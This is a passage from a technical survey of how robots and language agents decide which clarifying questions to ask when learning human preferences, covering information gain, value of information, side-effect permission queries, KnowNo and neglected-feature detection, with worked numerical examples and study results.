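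One popular measure is the volume removed. The learner's belief starts with a total probability of 1, and an answer leaves only the part of the belief that would have produced that answer. An answer with probability P removes 1 − P, so the expected volume removed is

1 − sum of P(answer)² over all answers

With two possible answers, the maximum is 0.5, when both are equally likely. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out that a choice between two identical trajectories reaches this maximum, since the person has to pick at random. The answer teaches the robot nothing. Robots that used the measure had worked reasonably well in practice only because their search for the best question usually got stuck before finding this optimum.

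Bıyık and colleagues recommend information gain instead, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the weights. It is equal to

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known

with both terms in bits. The second term measures how much the person would hesitate. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the information gain is zero. The measure therefore favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person finds easy.

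In the earlier example, where the laptop weight is equally likely to be 3 or 0, the robot could ask the teacher to choose between paths A and B or ask about the laptop directly.

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two identical paths? | 0.5 | 0 |
| Path A or path B? (beta = 1) | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| "Does the distance to the laptop matter?" (right 90% of the time) | 0.5 | 0.53 |

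Volume removed doesn't distinguish between these questions. Bıyık and colleagues ran a user study with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. Participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier to answer. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

But information gain can favour a feature that never changes the best action. Suppose there is a fork at the far end of the table, and the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the distance to it matters. A perfect answer about the fork provides 1 bit, compared with 0.88 bits for the laptop at 30%, so a robot that maximises information gain asks about the fork. If no sensible path goes near the fork, however, the answer about it is worth 0, while the answer about the laptop is worth 1.4.

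Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the outcome is the logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the truth. They compared the two measures on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users, using the same language model and belief-tracking method for both. With GPT-5.4-mini, using information gain gave similar correctness but required more clarification questions. A small Llama model scored 0.55 out of 1 after 5.6 questions when it used the value of information, but stayed below 0.54 with information gain even when it asked up to nine.

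For reward learning, information gain has the advantage of not requiring a list of future tasks. The answer about the fork may become useful if the robot later has to set the table, but a robot that counts only today's trip past the laptop will undervalue that answer.

### Questions that only help together

Planning a whole sequence of questions is usually too hard to compute, so most learners choose the best single question, get the answer and choose the next one the same way. This can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination.

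Suppose a robot could take a shortcut through a closed door and across a rug. The shortcut adds 4 to the robot's reward if the owner is happy with both and subtracts 10 otherwise. The owner allows each with probability 0.5, independently. If the robot asks about the door and hears "yes", the shortcut still has an even chance of losing 10, so the robot avoids it regardless of the answer. Asking only about the door is therefore worth 0, and so is asking only about the rug.

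Both answers together are worth 0.25·4 = 1. Suppose each question subtracts 0.3 from the robot's payoff. The robot can ask about the door first and ask the second question only after a "yes". Its questions then subtract 0.45 on average, for an average net gain of 0.55. A robot that looks only one question ahead never asks the first question.

### When to stop, and why demonstrations may come first

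Bıyık and colleagues subtract each question's cost from its information gain. At each step, the robot looks for the question with the largest difference, and stops asking if that difference is negative. They justify this rule by arguing that answers overlap, so several questions together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. If no single question is worth its cost, then no set of questions is either.

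This holds for questions fixed in advance, but not if the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. Suppose a teacher cares about either the laptop or a page of notes, and wants the mug to give that object either a wide or a narrow berth, with all four combinations equally likely. "Which object matters?" provides 1 bit and costs 1.05. "Does the laptop need a wide berth?" provides 0.81 bits and costs 0.85, as does the same question about the notes. Each question alone costs more than the information it provides, so under the rule, the robot stops. But if the robot first asks which object matters and then asks about that object's berth, it gets 2 bits at a cost of 1.9.

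The 2019 paper also claimed a guarantee that choosing one question at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) accept in a longer article, *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, that information gain has no such guarantee, for the same reason. Their stopping rule is therefore better seen as a sensible approximation.

The cost can also reflect how hard a question is to understand. In one version, a preference query has a lower cost when the two trajectories differ much more in one feature than in any other. Paths A and B differ by 0.6 in total laptop distance but also by 0.4 in distance to the person. Two paths that differ only in laptop distance would have a lower query cost, and comparing them would be close to asking about the feature itself.

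The 2021 article also argues that a robot gains at least as much information by collecting demonstrations before its preference queries as after them, because a demonstration is equally informative whenever the teacher gives it, while the robot can choose better queries once it has seen one. In simulations, starting with demonstrations had a small but consistent advantage. Having a demonstration at all made a much larger difference. In a driving task, one demonstration and 10 queries taught the robot as much as 30 queries alone. More demonstrations didn't always help, and in a reaching task three poor ones led to slower learning than one.

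The argument assumes that questions don't change how people demonstrate. This is doubtful for neglected features, because asking about the laptop may draw the teacher's attention to it and make the next demonstration more informative. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, for example, the robot names a neglected feature before it asks for new demonstrations. A robot can combine questions with demonstrations by collecting a few demonstrations, asking about what they seem to leave out, and then collecting more.

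Fitzgerald and colleagues (2022) present *INQUIRE*, an algorithm that chooses both the type of question and its content instead of following a fixed order. It compares demonstrations, corrections and preference queries by their information gain, and the designer can assign each type a different cost. The best type changes with what the robot already knows.

### Asking permission for side effects

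Some questions are about what a robot may change on the way to its goal. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that must reach a switch in an office with carpets, boxes and doors. Each feature is part of the office's state, such as whether a carpet is clean. The robot knows it may change some features and must not change others. It leaves the rest unchanged until the user gives permission.

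The robot asks only about features it would want to change under some possible set of permissions. In one example, the quickest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. The carpet, the door and those two boxes are therefore relevant. A third box and another door are irrelevant because no best route ever involves them. The two relevant boxes are worth asking about only if the robot may open the door.

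Users may tolerate only a few questions, so Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask about k features at once. The maximum regret of a set of k features is the most the robot could lose, whatever the permissions turn out to be, by asking about that set instead of the best one. The robot picks the set with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose it has a safe but slow route and three possible shortcuts. One crosses rugs 1 and 2 and saves 10 minutes, one crosses only rug 1 and saves 7, and one crosses only rug 3 and saves 8. The robot may ask about two rugs.

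| Rugs the robot asks about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The user would have allowed only rug 3 | 8 minutes |
| 1 and 3 | The user would have allowed only rugs 1 and 2 | 3 minutes |
| 2 and 3 | The user would have allowed only rugs 1 and 2 | 10 minutes |

A greedy method starts with the fastest shortcut and asks about rugs 1 and 2, although asking about rugs 1 and 3 has a much smaller maximum regret. If the user allows each rug with probability 0.5, asking about 1 and 3 also saves more time on average, 5.75 minutes compared with 4.25. If the probability is 0.9, the greedy choice saves more, 8.73 minutes compared with 7.83. In simulations with ten rugs, Zhang and colleagues' method also outperformed the greedy one except when permission was almost certain or very unlikely.

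A learner can also use regret to decide when to stop asking. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the learner stops once its maximum regret has fallen to an acceptable level. This method needs no probabilities, but it can lead to questions about very unlikely cases.

In Zhang and colleagues' method, a badly chosen question wastes time but doesn't compromise safety, because everything the user hasn't permitted stays locked. This protection depends on truthful answers and a complete list of features, since the robot can't lock a feature it doesn't represent, such as the page of notes in the earlier example. If the robot has no safe route, it has to ask. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh try to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions about side effects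 as possible.

### KnowNo: asking when several options remain plausible

KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), controls how often a robot makes mistakes. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a confidence score. The robot acts if only one option is plausible and asks a person if more than one is. For example, "put the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if there is a metal bowl and a plastic one.

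The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to decide what counts as plausible:

1. The designers collect example situations in which they know the right option, and record the model's score for it in each.
2. They choose a tolerated error rate, say 10%, and set a cut-off that the right option's score reaches in slightly more than 90% of the examples. With 99 examples, the right option must reach it in at least 90.
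3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the scores are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, two options remain and the robot asks.

The set of remaining options then includes the right one at least 90% of the time, even if the model's scores are poor estimates of probability. With poor scores, the robot keeps more options and asks more often. If the person always picks correctly when asked, the robot chooses the right option at least 90% of the time.

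The guarantee holds on average over new situations that resemble the examples. The 90% rate may not hold for a particular user or an unusually difficult instruction, and the guarantee can fail if the robot moves to a different kind of kitchen. It also doesn't cover whether the arm carries out the chosen step properly, limit the number of questions, or give more weight to serious mistakes. Choosing the wrong mug and putting metal in a microwave both count as one error, whereas a value-of-information calculation would weigh them very differently.

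### Decision rules for language agents

Language agents rarely have an explicit list of weights or actions, so recent methods use a language model to produce the theory's inputs. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk et al., 2025) treats clarification as experimental design and chooses questions by information gain. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) also accounts for how much a wrong choice would matter. Its language model assigns probabilities to what the user might want and predicts how the user would answer each candidate question. The agent then calculates how much each question would improve its final choice on average, subtracts a fixed cost per question, and asks the best question if the result is positive.

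One test by Dong and colleagues mixes guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. The agent asked more questions about diseases, since it had no fallback that loses little, like the detour. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The alternatives include asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model is confident enough. Dong and colleagues picked the best one separately for each cost.

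| Cost per question | Score with the value-of-information rule | Score of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The rule does best when the cost of asking is low. At a cost of 0.20, it does worse than never asking. That shouldn't happen on average if the agent's estimates are right, so the agent was probably overestimating the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals, and the method inherits these errors. It also looks only one question ahead.

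Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the user correct the agent after it acts. Acting then provides information too, so asking first is worthwhile only if it works better than acting and fixing the result. In their tests with a small Llama model, theirs was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible. Correcting afterward isn't an option when a mistake is irreversible, as when coffee spills on a keyboard.

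Their method also did well on a benchmark of household cooking tasks, in which a simulated user has preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. These preferences resemble features, but the agent uses the answers to plan a meal, not to learn weights.

### Numbers that have to come from measurement

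A learner can use the theory to decide whether to ask only if it already has the probability that a feature matters, the loss from each mistake, the reliability of the answers and the cost of asking. Earlier behaviour provides some evidence about whether a feature matters, and designers can often estimate the losses. The cost of asking is the hardest to estimate, and the methods above mostly assume a value for it.

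Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question and describe modelling mental effort as an open research problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set a word limit for each message and count only the excess as a cost, so in their main tests a question of up to 100 words has no cost. In the cooking tasks, they assign a cost of 0.0005 to each question, where satisfying every preference is worth 1. Bıyık and colleagues tuned the cost on simulated users so that questioning would stop at about the right time, which avoids having to compare a person's time with bits of information.

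These choices can decide whether the robot should ask. In the laptop example, the less reliable answer is worth 1.02, so the robot should ask if the question costs 0.5 but not if it costs 1.5. The cost also depends on the type of question. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues report an average physical demand of 3.8 for preference queries, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who gave demonstrations by moving the arm by hand.

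A fixed cost per question also leaves out fatigue, repetition and the timing of the interruption. The value of an answer also changes during a task, because it can't improve steps the agent has already taken. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that an answer about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task.

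## Experiments that ask people which feature explains their choice

Some of the evidence on how reliably people answer feature queries comes from experiments in which they choose between two options and then say which features explain their choice. These experiments can test whether explanations help a learner that already has a list of features people recognise, so they can't show what happens when a feature is missing from the list or has no obvious name. The two main studies, from 2018 and 2024, also didn't compare feature queries with demonstrations.

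### How an explanation changes the learner's belief

Basu and colleagues, who ask which feature was most responsible for each preference, assume that a teacher is more likely to name a feature that contributed more to the difference in reward between the two trajectories:

P(teacher names f) = exp(beta·|w·d|) / sum of the same expression over all features

Here d is the difference in the feature's total between the two trajectories, and beta applies to the explanations, which may be more or less reliable than the choices. (The paper's main formula takes the absolute value of d alone, which works if every feature is set up so that more is better. The version above also handles negative weights.)

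In the earlier mug example, two teachers each preferred path B to path A by 0.9. One was worried about the laptop, and the other wanted the coffee within reach. The table shows how likely each teacher is to name each feature when beta is 1.

| Feature | Size of contribution, laptop teacher | Chance of naming it | Size of contribution, coffee teacher | Chance of naming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | 0.4 | 15% | 0.4 | 19% |
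| Height | 0.1 | 11% | 0.1 | 14% |
| Distance to laptop | 1.8 | 60% | 0 | 13% |
| Distance to person | 0.4 | 15% | 1.4 | 53% |

The teacher's choice of path B leaves a 50:50 belief unchanged. If the teacher then names the laptop, the belief in the laptop teacher rises to 82%, or to 97% with a beta of 2.5 for explanations.

The model treats the choice and the explanation as independent once the weights are fixed, so a teacher who picks the wrong path by mistake can still give useful information by naming the right feature. However, the learner doesn't check whether the two answers fit together. For example, it would be odd for a teacher to pick path A and give the laptop as the reason, because path A is the one that passes close to it. Basu and colleagues mention a stricter model that would take this into account, but they didn't use it.

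### Simulated and real drivers

Basu and colleagues tested the method on driving styles, using seven features: closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, keeping to the right lane and not reversing. They prepared 7,000 queries in advance, and the learner chose among them by volume removed, meaning how much of the space of possible rewards a query was expected to rule out. Every trajectory was the best under some plausible reward, so teachers were in effect comparing reward functions.

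The simulations used 20 true rewards and up to 40 queries. With perfect teachers, the learner that also asked about features put more probability on the true weights, and its driving lost less reward in new situations. The evidence for improvement was weakest for its single best guess at the weights (p = 0.02).

The advantage remained when the simulated teachers made mistakes. However, Basu and colleagues gave these teachers a different choice reliability for each method, based on a pilot study, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Another simulation isolated that effect by keeping every choice perfect and varying only the reliability of the explanations. When the explanations were random, the learner did about as well as with choices alone, and it improved steadily as the explanations became more reliable.

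In the user study, ten students with at least a year's driving experience each answered 20 plain preference queries and 20 with the added question. The system learned one reward from each set, and the students then compared the resulting driving in ten new situations. They chose the car trained with feature queries 74% of the time. They also rated its driving higher on matching what they wanted, matching what they expected, being a car they would like to ride in, and balancing safety and efficiency. On a 7-point scale, they rated the feature queries 5.8 on average for usefulness and 5.9 for making the car's workings more transparent.

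The 74% comes from about 100 choices, but only ten people made them, so it is a rough estimate. The study also gave both methods the same number of queries, although a query with an explanation asks for two answers. A choice carries at most 1 bit, and naming one of seven features can carry up to 2.8 more. Twenty queries with explanations could provide as much information as 76 plain ones. A test that gave each method equal time would better show whether the extra question is worth asking.

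### Why the choices became more reliable

In the pilot, Basu and colleagues fitted a separate beta to people's choices under each method. Beta was 1.6 for plain preference queries and 5.65 when a feature question followed. If one trajectory is better by 0.5, a person with a beta of 1.6 picks it 69% of the time, and a person with a beta of 5.65 picks it 94% of the time.

Basu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the comparisons were easier. To make the explanations informative, their algorithm picked pairs of trajectories that differed in only a few features. Participants in the main study agreed that the feature questions themselves helped them compare, with an average rating of 6.3 out of 7. The pilot can't separate the two effects, because the pairs changed along with the question. Showing the same pairs with and without the feature question would have separated them.

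*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are almost equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hard to notice. This distinction helps to interpret the two figures. The noisy-choice model already accounts for the first kind, because beta multiplies the difference in reward. A higher beta therefore suggests that the differences were easier to notice, as they would be if two paths differed only in their distance from the laptop.

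Xing also shows that when choices reveal little, the number of comparisons needed to find the better option is proportional to 1/(beta·difference)². Raising beta from 1.6 to 5.65 would therefore cut that number by a factor of about 12, so much of the gain in the user study could come from easier comparisons rather than from the explanations.

A learner that assumes a single beta can also go wrong when people judge some pairs more reliably than others. In one of Xing's examples, three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and people favour the better option in every pair. But the difference between the middle option and the worst is much easier to notice than the other differences. Because the middle option wins that comparison by a wide margin, the learner ranks it first.

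There is some evidence that telling people what to look for improves their judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models for language-model replies, compared ways of collecting human preferences. When annotators saw only the conversation and two replies, their preferences raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. When they also saw notes that included the attributes a good reply should have, the gain was 1.1 points. The notes also contained guidelines and a task description, so the attributes may explain only part of the difference.

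### Letting teachers say "I don't know"

Some choices have no main reason, so Basu and colleagues simulated teachers who skip the feature question when no feature stands out. They counted no feature as standing out when the chance of naming each one was within 0.066 of an equal share, a threshold taken from a pilot study. The table gives the results for one true reward after 40 queries. "Close" weights point in nearly the same direction as the true ones.

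| Teacher and learner | Probability of the true weights | Total probability of close weights |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher has to answer | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Teacher may skip, learner doesn't plan for it | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| Teacher may skip, learner plans for it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.9 instead of 0.8.)

Skipping probably helps because a teacher who has no main reason but has to name one gives a nearly random answer, which the learner then treats as evidence. The result in the last row is surprising, because a learner that predicts skips should be able to avoid questions people can't answer, but this one did about as badly as one that never asked about features.

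Basu and colleagues suspect that the model of skipping interacts badly with volume removed. This is plausible, because volume removed can favour questions that teach the learner nothing. The figures come from a single true reward, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The figures support letting people skip the question, but not using volume removed to plan for skips.

### Comparing one feature at a time

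Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask for more detail. In their mushroom-foraging example, the teacher says which of two mushrooms is better, compares them on each feature ("Do you prefer the colour of A or B?"), and then describes in words which features were important. The learner fits its reward to both kinds of comparison, weighting them equally.

Asking which feature explains a choice works only if each feature contributes separately to the reward. Peng and colleagues point out that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having a view on the size or bounciness of balls. A feature's importance can also depend on context. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), the system shows a person two situations and asks in which one a particular feature is better respected. It can then learn, for instance, that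 the same distance between a mug and a laptop is less acceptable when the mug is full.

The description allows Peng and colleagues to infer something from silence. They assume that any feature the teacher leaves out didn't matter to the choice, and use this to create extra training data. Suppose each mushroom has two features, the first of which is its poison content:

- Mushroom A is (0, 1) and mushroom B is (10, 2).
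- The teacher prefers A and mentions only the first feature.
- The learner swaps the values of the second feature, which gives (0, 2) and (10, 1).
- It adds a new comparison to its data, in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1).

Either feature could explain the original choice, because A has less of both. A teacher with weights of 0 and −1 would also prefer A, but would choose (10, 1) in the new pair, so the extra comparison is evidence against those weights. The two comparisons favour a negative weight on poison and a second weight closer to zero, because the winner has less of the second feature in one comparison and more of it, by the same amount, in the other.

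The learner creates a new comparison for every combination of unmentioned features it can swap. If a mushroom has six features, the learner gets 2^5 − 1 = 31 new comparisons when the teacher mentions one feature, seven when the teacher mentions three, and none when the teacher mentions all six. The method should therefore help most when few features matter.

Peng and colleagues found similar results in simulations using mushrooms with six features, where the reward depended on one, three or all six of them. The full method needed the fewest examples in each case, and its advantage was larger when fewer features mattered. Results were slightly worse without either the feature comparisons or the inference from unmentioned features, and worst with only plain comparisons between mushrooms.

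A second task used flights with eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. The descriptions came from an earlier study in which people had to convey a reward function in their own words, and GPT-4 identified the features each one mentioned. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than plain comparisons, even though some descriptions were untidy ("more stops good, but long length of stops bad").

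Peng and colleagues then ran the mushroom task with 36 people, divided into three groups of 12. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared every feature, and the third did both and described the important features. Each person answered 30 queries. The rewards learned from the third group's answers were the most accurate, especially when few features mattered.

The second group took longer than the first and found the task harder and more frustrating. The third group did not differ significantly from the first on any of these measures. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that describing what matters is more natural than giving feedback on every feature. But the third group did everything the second did and also wrote a description. Unless writing the description made the feature comparisons easier, the result probably reflects chance or differences between the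 people in each group. With 12 people per group, the study could easily miss a real increase in effort.

### What people leave unsaid

The mushroom study was a weak test of whether the features people leave unmentioned are ones that don't matter to them. Peng and colleagues gave participants the reward functions and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so participants could see which features affected the score and had little reason to leave one out. People describing what they themselves want aren't given a reward function, so they may leave out features that matter to them.

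People also tend to leave out what they take for granted. Someone who asks a robot to bring coffee is unlikely to add that the mug should stay upright. Research on conversation gives a reason. *Hey, guess what* (2026) discusses how listeners react when a speaker mentions something that normally goes without saying. If they hear that someone thanked their boss, for example, they may conclude that this person doesn't usually do so, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. A speaker who wants to avoid that impression has to leave the obvious unsaid.

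People may also be unable to name a feature. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a speaker looks into a refrigerator and mentions the bananas and apples but not the pears. Participants were about twice as likely to attribute the omission to inability when the speaker was non-native. Similarly, when a teacher doesn't mention the angle of a robot's wrist, a learner can't be sure whether the teacher was unable to name it or left it out for another reason.

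In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked in language-model replies and to tick reasons from a list. Four annotators who worked on the same 100 items agreed moderately on which reply was better, but hardly at all on the passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the annotators weren't necessarily disagreeing, since each may have left out reasons they would have endorsed if asked. The researchers didn't ask them, so this remains an interpretation. If it is right, an unticked reason is weak evidence that the annotator doesn't care about it.

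A learner can still use silence as evidence if it accounts for how likely the teacher was to mention the feature. Suppose a feature has a 50% chance of mattering, and teachers never mention features that don't matter. The more often teachers mention features that do matter, the further their silence lowers that chance.

| Chance of mentioning the feature if it matters | Chance that it matters after the teacher leaves it out |
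|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

For a feature that people usually take for granted, silence therefore changes almost nothing, and the learner would have to ask about it directly.

Peng and colleagues' method partly protects against this problem. They considered taking an omission to mean that the feature never matters, but chose the more cautious reading that it didn't matter for the particular values being compared. If two paths keep the mug equally upright, nobody will give uprightness as the reason for choosing one of them. Swapping the two equal values changes nothing, so the learner draws no conclusion about uprightness. Under the first reading, it would conclude that tipping the mug is acceptable.

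The protection is only partial. Suppose the teacher mildly dislikes a mushroom's second feature but mentions only the poison, because it matters far more. The extra comparison is still correct, since the teacher would avoid the poison either way. But it pulls the second feature's weight toward zero, and the learner needs other comparisons to correct this.

Another way to limit the damage is to penalise reliance on a feature instead of deleting it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to decide which parts of a scene are relevant to an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". It then penalises the learned reward for changing when an irrelevant part changes. Strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh this penalty, whereas setting the irrelevant parts to zero would throw away useful information whenever the language model was wrong. In a task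 with a mug, a laptop and a person, the system performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn from language, and used up to 4.7 times less data.

The language model supplies common sense about what people usually want, which helps with features they take for granted but less with unusual wishes. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which also uses a language model to remove features that seem irrelevant, reports that this approach fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Its study of 12 people couldn't measure how often that happens, because the researchers told participants which preference to teach.

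Teachers may also fail to mention a feature because they overlooked it. A teacher who doesn't notice a laptop while comparing two paths for the robot won't name it as the reason for the choice. Asking for an explanation can therefore reveal what influenced a choice, but not what the teacher failed to consider, unless the robot mentions the overlooked feature first, as Merker and colleagues' robot does.

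### Correcting the learner's guesses

The largest of these experiments let people correct the learner's interpretation of their choices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and 449 choose between films. A language model produced ten features for each domain, such as privacy for the dilemmas and humour for the films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what it implied and could keep or remove each one. Others could change the rating in each statement, for example from "like" to "indifferent". A third group only made choices.

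This design avoids two weaknesses of the earlier studies. Participants expressed their own preferences, and Wojtowicz and colleagues compared learners with and without the corrections on the same person's choices. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from the corrections, not from easier comparisons. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the learner hadn't seen.

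| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove a statement | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change a rating | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The fall of 0.7 points isn't statistically significant. The corrections helped most when the learner had seen only a few choices, and the two learners converged as they saw more.

Participants also preferred summaries of their tastes that included their corrections, even when accuracy didn't improve. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a learner has become more accurate. The same limitation applies to the high ratings for feature queries in Basu and colleagues' study, but the 74% figure is better evidence because those participants judged the driving itself.

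Restricting the learner to the ten features had a larger effect than the corrections and required no explanations from participants. It raised accuracy by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with using ten random combinations of the underlying data. A standard statistical method that finds the ten directions with the most variation, without naming them, did as well for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas.

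### Reasons as training data for reward models

In an experiment on robot navigation, a learner also got much of the benefit of reasons without asking for them. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road paths, along with reasons such as "safe clearance" and "smoothness". They trained a neural network to predict both the preferred path and the reasons for it. They also tried a simple penalty that discourages large rewards and sudden changes in reward along a path. The robots then learned to navigate from the task's own reward combined with the learned human reward. The table gives the results for the higher of two weights on the human reward.

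| What the reward model learned from | Reached the goal without a collision | Raters preferred its paths |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and the penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and the penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to the choices nearly tripled the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the robot's paths. But the penalty alone did better, and adding reasons to it brought no improvement on either measure, although the robots kept a little further from obstacles with both. With only three raters, small differences mean little, but the result shows why an experiment on feature queries should include a well-regularised learner that doesn't ask. Neither Basu and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues included that comparison.

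Developers of language models use reasons in a similar way. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite the passages that annotators disliked, using the reasons the annotators had ticked, and then trained it to prefer each improved version. In head-to-head comparisons by human judges, the resulting model earned an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on ordinary choices between two replies. Collecting the detailed feedback took only 9% longer. The experiment didn't include a version without the reasons, so some or all of the gain may have come from knowing which passages to rewrite.

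*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) applies the idea to reward models that write their reasoning before they judge a reply. It turns people's written reasons into checklists and rewards the model both for covering the same points and for reaching the right verdict. This worked better than training on verdicts alone. Training on the reasons alone failed because the model learned to give good reasons followed by a verdict that contradicted them.

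## Experiments that detect neglected features and ask about them

Before a robot can ask about a neglected feature, it needs some sign of which feature that is. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues look for this sign in how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A teacher who is trying to keep a mug upright will hold it at about the same angle every time, while a feature that nobody is controlling tends to vary more.

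### Finding neglected features from their variance

The robot starts by calculating the variance of each feature across the n demonstrations:

variance = sum of (value − mean)² / (n − 1)

Suppose the mug passes the laptop at 10, 40 and 25 centimetres in three demonstrations. The mean is 25, the squared differences from it are 225, 225 and 0, and the variance is 450/2 = 225. (The real method uses the feature's total along each trajectory, but a single distance keeps the example short.)

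Whether a variance of 225 is high depends on the feature, because some features vary a lot even when the teacher is careful. Merker and colleagues therefore use simulation to estimate what variance to expect for each feature. With four features, there are 16 sets that a teacher might attend to. For each set, a simulated teacher with a beta of 80 on the attended features and 0 on the others produces 20 demonstrations. The researchers repeatedly draw 10 of the 20 and record the variances. They then fit two chi-squared distributions per feature, one for teachers who attend to it and one for teachers who don't.

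With three demonstrations, the likelihood of a variance v under the chi-squared model is (1/m)·exp(−v/m), where m is the average variance under the condition being considered. The table uses made-up averages and assumes that each feature has a 50% prior probability of being neglected.

| Feature | Values (cm) | Variance | Average if attended | Average if neglected | Chance of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
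| Distance to laptop | 10, 40, 25 | 225 | 50 | 200 | 88% |
| Distance to person | 60, 70, 65 | 25 | 50 | 200 | 27% |
| Height | 10, 20, 15 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 91% |

The distance to the person and the height have the same variance, but that variance suggests attention to the distance and neglect of the height. The robot then multiplies the probabilities for individual features to compare whole sets. The most probable set of neglected features is the laptop and the height, at 59%, followed by all three features at 21%. Multiplying is a simplification because it treats the variances as independent, while a detour around the laptop also changes the distance to the person.

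Low variance can be misleading too. If the laptop is in a far corner during every demonstration, the distance to it may barely change whether or not the teacher pays attention to that distance. Merker and colleagues list such gaps in the training situations as one cause of underspecified features. A variance test calibrated on more varied situations would tend to misclassify the distance as a feature the teacher was attending to.

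Neglect and indifference can both produce a high variance, because both bring the product of beta and the weight close to zero, so the variance alone doesn't show which one occurred. To avoid unnecessary questions, the robot first removes features that a language model, GPT-5.2, classifies as irrelevant. The model is asked whether a typical person would expect ignoring the feature to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and is told to answer no if this is unclear. In the mug task, this removes the distances to the apple, bowl, fork and marker, and reduces the number of sets to compare from 256 to 16.

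The filter reflects what people usually want, so someone who cares about the bowl for a personal reason will never be asked about it, and someone who is happy for the mug to pass right by the laptop will still be asked about that.

### Asking for new demonstrations and reweighting the old ones

The robot tells the teacher, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns one set of weights from all the demonstrations. For the old demonstrations, beta is low for the laptop feature and high for the others, and for the new ones this is reversed.

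Suppose ten old demonstrations average a total laptop distance of 1.3 metres and three new ones average 1.7. A learner that pools them would try to match an average of 1.39, which is still close to the value from when the teacher neglected the laptop. With the separate betas, the laptop weight depends almost entirely on the three new demonstrations. The old demonstrations still determine the other weights, so little harm is done if the teacher tips the mug slightly while concentrating on the laptop.

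In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this method learned better rewards than asking about randomly chosen features. It did almost as well as a version that was given the features the simulated teacher had neglected. It still outperformed random questions with two neglected features and with the four irrelevant objects on the table, but the size of the advantage depended on which features were neglected.

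The exception was height. When the simulated teacher neglected only height, the robot's reward was high from the start because demonstrations that did well on the other three features also happened to keep the mug low. Asking about a neglected feature can therefore help little if the robot already handles it well by luck.

### Twelve people teaching a real arm

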